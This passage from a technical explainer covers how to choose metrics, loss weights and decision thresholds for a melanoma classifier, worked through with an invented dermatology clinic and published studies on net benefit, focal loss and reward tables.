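Net benefit also depends on calibration. Developers calculate it at the threshold that the harm ratio implies, so a model whose probabilities are too low will flag too few lesions and score badly even if it ranks them well. A related metric, expected cost, adds up the weighted errors at whichever threshold makes the sum smallest. Van Calster and colleagues compared the two metrics on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women. They counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, which implies a threshold of 10%, but expected cost was lowest at 6% because ADNEX had underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. A developer who plans to recalibrate the final model should recalibrate every candidate before comparing them by net benefit, because otherwise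 a model with better ranking could lose due to an easily fixed calibration error.

### The ISIC challenges

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs public challenges in which teams classify images of skin lesions, and it has changed its ranking metric several times. In 2016 the organisers ranked diagnostic entries by average precision. In 2017 they used the mean of two AUCs, one for melanoma and one for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. In 2018 and 2019 teams had to sort images into several diagnoses, and the organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy. They used a single AUC in 2020, for melanoma against everything else, and partial AUC above 80% sensitivity in 2024.

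Teams that worked towards these metrics were pursuing different goals. In 2018 there were seven diagnoses, and sensitivity for melanoma made up one seventh of the score, so a team gained as much from an equal improvement on a harmless type of lesion. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole also lowered the score no more than mistaking it for another cancer. A high place in that challenge is therefore weak evidence that a model meets a request to prioritize melanoma.

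The 2024 metric comes closer to "do not miss melanomas". It measures only the area under the ROC curve that lies above a sensitivity of 80%. A perfect model scores 0.2, and random guessing scores 0.02. Drawing straight lines between the invented clinic's three points, and from the last point to the top-right corner of the plot, gives an area of about 0.14. Dividing the unrounded area by 0.2 gives 0.71, the model's average specificity at sensitivities between 80% and 100%.

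The range still starts too low for a clinic that requires at least 95% sensitivity. About 0.12 of the model's score of 0.14 comes from sensitivities between 80% and 95%, which the specification rules out. A team could therefore climb the ranking by improving specificity at 85% sensitivity without changing it at 95%. Starting the range at 95% would solve that problem, but the score would then depend on very few melanomas.

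Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUC altogether. They think a demand such as finding at least 90% of cancers can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, even though it seems reasonable at face value. The invented clinic has the same problem, since the exchange rate for reaching its floor from point A falls from 65 to 10 when prevalence rises from 2% to 12%. This is a good reason not to derive a floor from a harm ratio, but it is a weaker objection when the floor comes from an outside standard.

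### Two sets of guidance

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives developers a procedure for choosing metrics in biomedical image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed it over two and a half years through workshops and repeated surveys. The recommendations are based mainly on expert agreement, because no method exists for proving that one set of metrics is better than another.

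The procedure starts with a problem fingerprint, a structured list of the properties that matter for choosing metrics. The user first identifies the type of task, which for a photograph of a single lesion is image-level classification. The user also records whether some errors are worse than others, whether anyone can quantify how much worse, whether the prevalence in the dataset matches that in the target population, and whether the scores need to be calibrated. The user then follows a decision tree that turns the fingerprint into a pool of metrics.

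In one entry, the user specifies how the model's scores become decisions, and two of the options match formal versions of the clinician's request. If the user wants to reach a target value, such as a sensitivity of 95%, the procedure recommends fixing that value and reporting a second metric, such as specificity. The user has to use separate data to find the threshold that gives the target value. If the decision rests on costs and benefits, the procedure recommends net benefit or expected cost. In every case, it also recommends a metric that covers many thresholds, normally AUC.

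Under the cost-benefit option, the invented clinic would use net benefit or expected cost, together with AUC and a calibration metric. The clinic's floor falls under the other option. The procedure recommends several complementary metrics, so the clinic could report metrics from both options, but its developers would still need a rule for choosing when the two disagree.

Maier-Hein and colleagues insist that the clinical problem should determine the metric. Developers often evaluate a model with the same formula they used to train it, but the group does not accept its use in training as a reason to choose it as a metric. They recommend accuracy only when all errors are equally serious, the dataset has the same prevalence as the target population, and the user does not want to compensate for rare classes.

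In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein and colleagues give an example of how much the judgement of a model can depend on the metric. A classifier finds 10 of 11 diseased cases and raises 100 false alarms among 10,100 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, which suggests a near-perfect system. Its expected cost, with equal weights for both errors, is 9.2 times that of the best strategy that ignores the images, which suggests a system far worse than useless. They consider the second judgement too strict and the first too generous, because more than 90% of biopsies would be unnecessary if this were a breast cancer screening programme. For screening, they find the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the model's classifications and the true diagnoses, more intuitive. Its value of 0.29 suggests a system that is better than chance but not really useful.

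For melanoma, even this middle verdict would be too harsh. The classifier needs 11 biopsies per cancer found, close to the average of 9.7 in the pooled studies of melanoma biopsies. If a miss counts as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier's expected cost is 199, compared with 1,089 for biopsying nothing. The normalised figure is then 0.18, down from 9.2 when the two errors were treated as equally harmful.

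Van Calster and colleagues are stricter about which metrics developers should use. They assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that reports the true probabilities. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for how harmful each type of error is. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither.

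Accuracy shows why the first criterion matters. Suppose each lesion in a group has a 2% probability of melanoma, and the threshold for flagging is 1%. A model that reports 2% is right to flag them all, but it misclassifies about 98 in 100. A model that wrongly reports 0.5% flags none and classifies about 98 in 100 correctly, so it has the higher accuracy. A similar problem occurred with ADNEX. After the researchers corrected its probabilities, most summary measures of classification got markedly worse, while every strictly proper measure improved.

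The recommended core set is AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Developers may add sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures.

This advice conflicts with the common habit of replacing AUC with AUPRC or F1 when a disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this habit confuses how rare a disease is in the population with the relative harm of errors, which depends on the decision the model supports. A rare disease can have a lower harm ratio than a common one.

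*Metrics Reloaded* also conflicts with the advice of Van Calster and colleagues, even though several people, including Van Calster, worked on both. For classifying mammograms, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend net benefit together with average precision, which takes account of how many flagged cases are real. Van Calster and colleagues reject AUPRC, the area that average precision estimates, because it ignores true negatives, who in medicine are patients spared an unnecessary procedure. A developer who already calculates net benefit has little need for average precision, since net benefit counts false positives directly and with an explicit weight. Both groups support net benefit, so it is the safest choice when the clinic has a harm ratio.

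### Metrics for choices during development

Guidance on metrics mostly covers how to report the performance of a finished model. By then, developers have already made many choices using some metric, often the validation loss (the loss function used in training, calculated on the validation set). Delahunt and colleagues tested whether metrics closer to the clinical goal lead to different choices. In each of two experiments, they kept the model design fixed and changed only the metric.

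The first concerned a device that diagnoses infection with *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by detecting movement in videos of fresh blood. If the blood coagulates, the worms can't move and the device may miss the infection, so the researchers built a classifier to detect coagulation. It scored one frame from each of seven videos per patient, and the score at a chosen position among the seven determined the patient's result.

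An automatic search then looked for the best settings in two runs. One maximised AUC over videos, which matched how the classifier had been trained, and the other maximised AUC over patients. The best settings from each run gave very similar ROC curves for videos, but those from the patient-level run gave a much better ROC curve for patients. Across the settings tried, the two AUCs were uncorrelated.

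The same mismatch can arise with melanoma if a clinic acts on a flag from either of two photographs of a lesion. A model that flags 80% of melanoma photographs but always makes the same error on both finds 80% of melanomas. One that flags 70% but makes independent errors finds 91%, so sensitivity per photograph ranks the two models in the opposite order to sensitivity per lesion. Independent errors also produce more false alarms per lesion, so developers should combine the scores for each lesion as the clinic will, then calculate every metric from the combined scores. If the specification is about patients, they should combine the scores for each patient.

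In the second experiment, Delahunt and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise twin pregnancies from ultrasound videos recorded without a trained sonographer. They trained it for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared metrics for choosing which epoch's model to keep. The project required a specificity of at least 90%.

| Metric on the validation set | What it suggested |
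|---|---|
| Validation loss | Stop at epoch 22 |
| AUC | No difference between epochs after about 20 |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Epoch 29 or later |
| Separation of the two score distributions | Epoch 35 |
| Partial AUC above 90% specificity | Epoch 39 |

Plots of the scores also showed poorer separation between twins and single pregnancies at epoch 22 than at epochs 29 to 39. This may be because the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A twin pregnancy with a predicted probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, while one with 30% adds 1.2, but both are misses at any threshold above 30%. A later model can therefore have a higher loss and still make better decisions at the threshold used for decisions. Its probabilities may be less reliable, so a clinic that wants to show them to patients should recheck their calibration first.

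The later models improved partly by giving very low scores to twins in early pregnancy, which are hard to recognise. The researchers thought the models would miss these cases anyway. A melanoma clinic might not accept a similar trade-off, in which a model misses more melanomas under the nails but does better elsewhere. A single metric would not reveal this, so the specification lists missed melanomas on the hands and feet separately.

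An important limitation of both experiments is that the researchers judged the chosen models on the same validation data they had used to choose them, with no separate test set. A model chosen for its high patient-level AUC will naturally score well on that metric in the same data, and part of its advantage may disappear with new patients. For the second experiment, the researchers show results for only one of five data splits, although they report similar behaviour in the others. The experiments show that the choice of metric can change which model is selected, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much patients would gain.

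### A floor and a goal in one metric

The clinic's specification is to maximize net benefit at a ratio of 99 while keeping sensitivity at 95% or higher and biopsies at 3,200 or fewer per 10,000 lesions. No metric discussed so far covers all three requirements. Net benefit and weighted sums of sensitivity and specificity both let a large enough reduction in biopsies make up for additional misses, even if sensitivity falls below 95%. Specificity at 95% sensitivity respects the 95% minimum but doesn't reward a model for exceeding it.

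Developers can build the limits into the metric by using two rules:

- If a candidate meets both limits, its score is its net benefit at r = 99.
- If it does not, its score is minus the total amount by which it breaks them, with sensitivity and the share of lesions flagged both written as proportions.

At a prevalence of 2%, any candidate that meets both limits has a net benefit above 0.015, so it ranks above any candidate that fails. Candidates that fail by a little rank above those that fail by a lot, so an automatic search can move toward candidates that meet the limits. The next table adds operating points from two other invented models, D and E.

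| Candidate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lesions flagged | Net benefit | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 11.4% | 0.0150 | −0.150 |
| B | 95% | 70% | 31.3% | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| C | 99% | 30% | 70.6% | 0.0129 | −0.386 |
| D | 93% | 85% | 16.6% | 0.0171 | −0.020 |
| E | 96% | 75% | 26.4% | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |

D has the highest net benefit but misses the floor, so the composite ranks E first. The developer should try lower thresholds for D before rejecting it, because it might meet the floor at one of them and still beat E.

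If D cannot meet the floor, the clinic should know how many more unneeded biopsies the floor leads to for each extra melanoma found. Compared with D, E finds 6 more melanomas and causes 980 more unneeded biopsies, or 163 per extra melanoma. That is above the agreed ratio of 99 but within the range of 65 to 180 consistent with the dermatologist's answers, so the floor is defensible here. If the figure had been 500, the clinic would have had good reason to reconsider either the floor or the ratio.

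The hard cutoff at 95% makes the composite sensitive to chance. With 40 melanomas in the validation set, each one changes sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points, and finding 38 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 83%. If a developer tries hundreds of candidates, some whose true sensitivity is below 95% will pass by chance. A higher minimum during development, such as 97%, gives some protection, but the final check still has to use the test set.

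The composite can be used to choose settings, a stopping point or a finished model, because these choices only require comparing scores. It cannot serve as the training loss, because it jumps at the limits and stays constant under most small changes to the model, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the model during training.

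## Putting the priority into the loss function

The composite metric cannot guide training, so developers need a separate loss, and they usually start from cross-entropy (the negative-logarithm loss). Plain cross-entropy counts an error on a melanoma the same as an equally large error on a mole. Developers usually change this with a class weight, a factor w that multiplies the loss on every melanoma.

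### A class weight is a harm ratio

Take a group of lesions that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose a share p of them are melanomas. The model gives all of them the same score s, so their average weighted loss is

−w × p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when w × p / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If w is 1, the best score is the true probability p, so plain cross-entropy pushes scores towards p. A larger w pushes them higher. With w = 99, the best score is 0.50 for a lesion with a 1% probability of melanoma and 0.84 for one with a 5% probability.

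Software often flags a lesion when s is above 0.5. By the formula, this happens when wp > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + w)

This is the clinic's decision rule with w in place of r. A developer who sets w to 19 and flags at 0.5 has decided that 19 unneeded biopsies are as bad as one miss, even if nobody asked the clinician about that trade-off.

In the formula, p is the proportion of training images that show melanoma, so w equals the clinic's harm ratio only if melanoma is as common in those images as in the clinic. Training on extra copies of melanoma images raises p and acts like additional weight on melanoma.

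### Two common errors

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes weights inversely proportional to how common each class is as the typical choice. At a prevalence of 2%, a melanoma gets a weight of 1/0.02 and a harmless lesion 1/0.98, so the ratio w is 49 whatever the clinician said. With unlimited data, these weights maximise balanced accuracy, which is why that metric implies the same ratio. In the invented clinic, a ratio of 49 leads to point A, but the dermatologist's answers lead to point B.

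Another error is to count the priority twice. Suppose the clinician's harm ratio is 19. A developer trains with w = 19, and a colleague who knows the decision rule then lowers the threshold to 5%. Weighting has already multiplied the odds of melanoma, p / (1 − p), by 19. In general, a weight w combined with a threshold t on the score acts like a harm ratio of

w × (1 − t) / t

Here that is 19 × 19, or 361. The table shows which option the invented clinic would end up with under several combinations.

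| Class weight | Threshold on the score | Effective harm ratio | Lowest probability that leads to a biopsy | Result in the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 5% | A |
| 19 | 50% | 19 | 5% | A |
| 19 | 5% | 361 | 0.28% | B |
| 49 | 50% | 49 | 2% | A |
| 99 | 50% | 99 | 1% | B |
| 99 | 1% | 9,801 | 0.01% | Biopsy every lesion |

With the clinic's own ratio of r = 99, double counting would mean biopsying all 10,000 lesions. A developer who wants to keep a class weight w for some other reason can avoid the error by setting the threshold to w / (w + r).

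### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed a loss for models that find objects in photographs by checking about 100,000 locations per image. Almost all of these locations contain only background that is easy to recognise, but their small losses add up and can overwhelm the losses from the few locations that contain an object. Focal loss shrinks the loss on easy examples. If q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label, then

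focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × log(q)

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2.

| Probability given to the correct label | Cross-entropy | Factor at γ = 2 | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

Focal loss can appear to prioritise melanoma. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of the 9,800 harmless lesions and 0.1 for each of the 200 melanomas, the melanomas account for 31% of the total cross-entropy but 97% of the focal loss.

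However, the factor depends only on q, so a badly misclassified mole counts as much as a melanoma with the same q. Raising γ shifts weight toward hard cases of both classes. If a model makes 40 misses and 980 false alarms, all with q = 0.1, the false alarms contribute 24.5 times as much focal loss as the misses.

A second setting, α, controls the preference between classes. Developers multiply the loss by α for melanomas and by 1 − α for harmless lesions, so a melanoma's weight relative to a harmless lesion's is α / (1 − α). Without α, the formula treats the two classes the same, and flagging at 0.5 implies a harm ratio of 1 for any γ. A harm ratio of 99 requires an α of 0.99.

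Lin and colleagues found that an α of 0.25 worked best with γ = 2, which gives the rare class the smaller weight. They explain that γ already reduces the loss from easy background, so the objects need less emphasis. Those values suited the detection of everyday objects, and PyTorch, a widely used software library, now uses them as the defaults in its *sigmoid_focal_loss* function. A developer who labels melanoma as the positive class and keeps the default α treats a miss as one third as bad as an unneeded biopsy. Flagging lesions when the model's output exceeds 0.5 would then catch only those with a melanoma probability above 75%. Optax, another library, applies no class weight by default, so "focal loss" can produce different priorities in different software.

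Focal loss also distorts probabilities. At γ = 2 and without α weighting, the score that minimises the loss is about 0.15 for a lesion with a 1% probability of melanoma. If a developer applied the clinic's 1% threshold to these scores, the clinic would biopsy almost every lesion, so the scores need recalibrating first.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the coding agent proposed focal loss for the eight-diagnosis request to put more emphasis on melanoma. They do not report α or γ, so it is unclear whether the loss favoured melanoma at all. Using γ alone would have shifted the emphasis to hard-to-classify images of all eight diagnoses. Melanoma sensitivity rose from 68% to 74% during development, but the agent could change the code over up to 30 rounds, so the rise is weak evidence that focal loss put more emphasis on melanoma.

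### Weights that fade during training

The formula for s assumes that the model has to compromise between melanomas and harmless lesions that look alike. A large neural network can often avoid this compromise by learning to classify every training image correctly, even the unusual ones. There are then no training errors for the weight to balance.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained deep networks on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share no longer depended clearly on the weights.

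The networks also ended up labelling individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine training runs. Even so, changing the weight by a factor of 65,536 seems to have had little effect.

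L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved part of the effect of class weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton point out that when developers use L2 regularisation this way, the strength of the clinical priority depends on a penalty they choose for other reasons. Removing images of one class changed the predictions, unlike reducing that class's weight.

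Despite these results, class weights can still be useful in medical projects, because developers often start from a pretrained model and train it only briefly. When Byrd and Lipton adapted a pretrained language model, which usually takes three or four epochs, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. A weight of 99 may therefore still have a large effect when training stops, but developers cannot tell from the formula how large it will be.

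*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal explanation of why the effect fades, based on margins, which measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) covers this work and reports that weights can still influence how well a model generalises if training stops after a finite number of steps.

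Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined the early phase of training using a small network and handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. With the unweighted loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With the weighted loss, it had improved on all of these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes how fast a network learns each distinction but not the solution it eventually reaches.

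Their explanation fits the eight-diagnosis request better than the melanoma-versus-nevus request. With only two classes, the simplified model has a single distinction to learn, so weights cannot change the order of learning. The experiment also used only 220 training images, and a network trained on thousands of skin photographs may behave differently.

### Losses that keep their effect

Some losses change the logit, the number a network converts to a probability. For two classes, the logit of a calibrated model is log(p / (1 − p)). *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shifts the logits according to how common each class is, either after training or inside the loss. At 2% prevalence, the full correction after training adds log(49), or about 3.9, to the melanoma logit. This multiplies the odds by 49, so the standard version again optimizes for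 balanced accuracy. A developer who wants the clinic's ratio of 99 would instead add log(99), or about 4.6, and flag cases where the result is above zero.

An adjustment after training can't fade, because training is over. Inside the loss it can, according to a theorem by Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*. They combined three kinds of adjustment in the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes is

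loss = ω × log(1 + exp(ι − Δ × m))

Here m is the example's margin. For each class, developers set the ordinary class weight ω, a shift ι to the logit, and a multiplier Δ on the logit.

The theorem concerns linear models that can classify every training example correctly. If training continues long enough, the weight ω and ι stop affecting the direction of the boundary, and only Δ still affects it. For an example with a large margin, a weight of 99 has about the same effect as reducing the margin by log(99), or 4.6. That reduction is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. Δ multiplies the margin, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow. If Δ is 0.5 for melanomas and 1 for harmless lesions, a melanoma needs twice the margin to reach the same small loss, so the boundary moves away from the melanomas.

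Kini and colleagues then trained deep networks on ten classes of images, five of which had 100 times as many examples as the other five. Balanced accuracy was 62.7% with plain cross-entropy, 67.3% with class weights, 78.2% with logit adjustment in the loss and 79.1% with the vector-scaling loss. They tuned the new losses on the same images they used to report results, which favours those losses. According to the theorem, the effect of logit adjustment should fade, but it did almost as well as vector scaling, probably because the networks were still far from the theorem's limit.

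In vector scaling, a smaller Δ for melanomas acts like a smaller weight on them early in training, and Kini and colleagues use ι to compensate. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) warns that the multiplier may do harm when one class is extremely rare, because many of its examples are then on the wrong side of the boundary, where a smaller Δ reduces the loss when it should be high. No formula converts a harm ratio of 99 into a value of Δ, so developers have to try several values and compare the results by net benefit.

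Combining logit adjustment with class-balanced sampling can cause double counting too. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on 100 classes of images in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Adding class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%.

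### Losses that target part of the ROC curve

If the clinician's priority is a range of sensitivity, developers can train for partial AUC. AUC is based on a count of correctly ordered pairs, which jumps as scores change, so developers replace the count with a smooth penalty for each pair, such as

log(1 + exp(score of harmless lesion − score of melanoma))

For the full AUC, the loss averages this penalty over all 1,960,000 pairs in the invented clinic. The part of the ROC curve above 80% sensitivity depends only on the 40 lowest-scoring melanomas, so a loss for that part uses 392,000 pairs. Above 95% sensitivity, the loss uses only the 10 lowest-scoring melanomas. If the clinic instead has a cap that requires specificity above 90%, the loss compares all the melanomas with the 980 highest-scoring harmless lesions.

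This directs training at the melanomas most likely to fall below the threshold, but it also makes training fragile. Networks learn from small batches of images, and at 2% prevalence about half of all random batches of 32 contain no melanoma. Developers have to construct batches that contain some, and keep a record of earlier scores to tell which melanomas rank lowest overall. Some of the lowest-scoring melanomas may also be mislabeled borderline lesions, and the loss would then concentrate on those errors.

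A partial AUC loss contains no harm ratio and trains the model only to rank lesions. Developers have to recalibrate the scores before the clinic can use a probability threshold.

### Training with a sensitivity floor

Constrained training handles a sensitivity floor by adjusting the class weight as training proceeds. Developers minimise the loss on harmless lesions while keeping the loss on melanomas below a limit. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into minimising

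loss on harmless lesions + w × (loss on melanomas − limit)

The multiplier w is a class weight. Because sensitivity changes in jumps, developers use the smooth loss to update the model and the measured sensitivity to update w:

1. Train for a short period with the current weight.
2. Measure sensitivity at a score of 0.5 on images that the model has not trained on.
3. Raise w in proportion to the shortfall if sensitivity is below 95%, and lower it if sensitivity is above 95%.
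4. Repeat until sensitivity settles near the floor.

The final weight, w, shows how many unneeded biopsies the floor requires to find one more melanoma. If the formula for s holds, w should settle between 65 and 490 in the invented clinic, because these are the exchange rates on either side of point B. If it settles at 300, the floor conflicts with the dermatologist's refusal to accept 180 unneeded biopsies for one more melanoma, and the developer should ask the dermatologist about the conflict.

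Step 2 must use separate images because a large network may find every melanoma it trained on, and w would then fall even if the network missed many new ones. Because these separate images influence the model, they cannot also serve as the test set. The weights' effect can also fade during training, so w could keep rising late in training with little effect on sensitivity. If the only aim is to meet the floor, lowering the threshold of a finished model does so without any of these steps.

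### Weighting or moving the threshold

The formula for s also provides the best argument against weighting the loss. For any fixed weight, s rises whenever p rises, so ideal weighted and unweighted models rank lesions in the same order and have the same ROC curve. The weight only changes which point on the curve a threshold of 0.5 selects, and a developer can select the same point by moving the threshold of an unweighted model.

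The unweighted model also has practical advantages. Its scores are meant to be probabilities, which the clinic's specification requires, whereas a model with w = 99 would give a patient with a 5% risk a score of 84%. If the clinic later changes its harm ratio from 99 to 150, it only has to lower the threshold from 1% to 0.66%. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for data with rare classes, likewise recommends adjusting the predictions after training if the class frequencies are known.

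Moving the threshold fails if the probabilities are wrong. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that an adjustment after training is unbiased only if the original model is calibrated to its training data. To apply the clinic's 1% threshold, the model must distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, but an overconfident network may report almost zero for both. Recalibration can correct some of this error. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes basing the adjustment on the class frequencies implied by the trained model's predictions instead of those in the training set. In twelve comparisons on two image datasets, this improved the results of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

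Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the model has not learned to tell the lesions apart. If melanomas under the nail score the same as harmless dark streaks there, a lower threshold flags both. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) makes this criticism of adjustments after training, which leave the network's features unchanged. Changing the loss might lead the network to learn better features, particularly when training is short or the model is too small to fit all the data.

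Some evidence suggests that the choice of loss can improve ranking. Lin and colleagues compared losses for object detection by average precision. Cross-entropy scored 30.2 with equal weights, 31.1 with moderate weighting in favour of objects (α = 0.75) and 28.7 with heavy weighting (α = 0.99, equivalent to a harm ratio of 99). Focal loss scored 34.0. Moving a threshold could not have produced these differences, because average precision doesn't depend on a single threshold. But object detection involves a far more extreme imbalance than a skin clinic, so the figures don't show that focal loss would rank melanomas better.

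Kini and colleagues did not adjust the plain model's threshold, so the balanced accuracies they report are less informative here. A fair test would recalibrate both models on the same images and compare their net benefit at r = 99.

Loss weights and decision thresholds share some limits. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in the training data and in use, and that a model trained on few examples of a rare class may not generalise to new examples. Neither a weight nor a threshold can make up for a training set without nail melanomas. A choice among several treatments needs a table of values, because a single weight or threshold can't cover it.

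For the invented clinic, the sensible starting point is plain cross-entropy with recalibrated probabilities and a 1% threshold. Its developers can also train a second candidate with a moderate weight, such as 7, the square root of 49. Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite earlier experiments in which square-root weights worked well. If the second candidate has the higher net benefit, the clinic can use it. If its weighted score follows the formula, the threshold for that score is 7 / (7 + 99), or 6.6%. If not, developers should recalibrate the score to true probabilities and apply the 1% threshold.

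## Reward tables for several diagnoses and treatments

A clinic can use a melanoma threshold only to decide whether to biopsy a lesion. Clinics also see other skin cancers and have options besides surgery. An actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer, usually needs only local treatment such as a cream. A basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, usually needs to be removed surgically, but missing one is far less dangerous than missing a melanoma.

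In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, 22 lesions turned out to be keratinocyte carcinomas, a group that includes basal cell carcinoma. The harm ratio does not cover these cancers. The researchers left all 22 out of their decision curves because they did not regard them as equivalent to benign lesions.

A reward table gives a value to every action for every true diagnosis. The actions need not match the diagnoses one to one. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the example of a scan that either shows a tumour or does not, where the doctor can operate, send the patient home or do more tests.

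A reward table for seven diagnoses and four actions has 28 entries. Only the differences in reward between actions for the same diagnosis affect which action is chosen, so developers can set the best action for each diagnosis to 0. That leaves 21 entries, and choosing a unit fixes one more, so clinicians have to supply 20 numbers. With two diagnoses and two actions, the same steps leave one number, the harm ratio.

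### The action with the highest expected reward

To choose an action, the clinic multiplies each reward by the probability of the diagnosis and adds up the results:

Expected reward of an action = sum over all diagnoses of (probability of the diagnosis × reward of the action for that diagnosis)

It then takes the action with the highest total. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) derives this rule from decision theory, where it is called maximising expected utility. The calculation takes almost no computing time, and *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) proposes using it instead of a classifier's usual last step of picking the diagnosis with the highest score.

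Suppose the invented clinic photographs a brown patch on a patient's cheek. The model assigns probabilities of 66% to actinic keratosis, 30% to a harmless lesion and 4% to melanoma. The clinic's reward table, also invented, expresses every value as a number of unneeded biopsies.

| Action | If melanoma | If actinic keratosis | If harmless | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | −300 | −10 | 0 | −18.60 |
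| Monitor | −99 | −5 | −0.2 | −7.32 |
| Treat locally | −200 | 0 | −0.5 | −8.15 |
| Excise | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.02 |

The most probable diagnosis is actinic keratosis, for which the best action is local treatment. But the 4% chance of melanoma contributes −8 to the expected reward of local treatment, so the clinic should excise the lesion.

The table preserves the clinic's harm ratio of 99, since monitoring scores 99 points lower than excision for a melanoma and 1 point higher for a harmless lesion. If a lesion can only be one or the other, dismissal has the highest expected reward when the probability of melanoma is below about 0.1%, monitoring between 0.1% and 1%, and excision above 1%.

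The right melanoma threshold depends on what else the lesion might be. For the patch on the cheek, 1% is too high. Excision remains the best action until the melanoma probability falls to about 0.45%, if the other two diagnoses stay in the same proportion to each other. The threshold is lower because the alternative to excision is a cream, and in this table putting cream on a melanoma does about twice as much harm as photographing it again.

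The rule needs accurate probabilities for every diagnosis. If the patch's true melanoma probability were 0.6% but the model reported 0.3%, the clinic would prescribe a cream when it should excise the patch. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) examines the loss from such errors, which decision theorists call regret, and how far recalibration reduces it.

Some entries are also hard to fill in because the value of an action can depend on later events and decisions, as *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* points out. The entry for monitoring a melanoma has to average over patients whose lesion has visibly changed by the next photograph, those whose lesion looks the same, and those who never come back.

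### A table written by dermatologists

Developers have sometimes written such tables themselves. Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020), in *CS-AF*, combined 96 classifiers for eight skin diagnoses and used a cost matrix, which is a reward table with penalties in place of rewards. They based two example matrices, one emphasising cancers and the other benign lesions, on published literature and some general principles. The matrix affected only each classifier's weight in the combined score. The system still chose the diagnosis with the highest score, so a lesion with combined scores of 30% for melanoma and 70% for mole was diagnosed as a mole whatever the matrix contained.

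Barata and colleagues trained a skin cancer model on a reward table that three dermatologists, all members of the research team, had agreed on. The table had a reward or penalty for every pair of true and predicted diagnoses, and the penalty for a mistake depended on the type of cancer. The study appears to be the first detailed test of expert-made tables in skin cancer.

The researchers started with an ordinary classifier trained on 10,015 images to recognise seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (together with intraepidermal carcinoma, a very early cancer) and four benign conditions. They then trained a second, small network by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct labels. This network receives the classifier's probabilities and its internal description of the image, and predicts a Q-value for each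 possible answer, which is the total reward to expect after giving that answer. During training, it usually gives the answer with the highest Q-value but sometimes a random one. The training program looks up the reward for that answer in the table and adjusts the network's prediction towards it.

Q-learning was designed for problems in which one action affects what happens next, as in a game. Here, the decision about one lesion does not affect which lesion comes next, so differences between Q-values should reflect only differences in expected reward. Barata and colleagues found that the number of lesions per training episode hardly mattered, which fits this reading. In principle, a developer could get a similar result without reinforcement learning by applying the reward table directly to well-calibrated probabilities. The researchers did not include this option in their comparisons.

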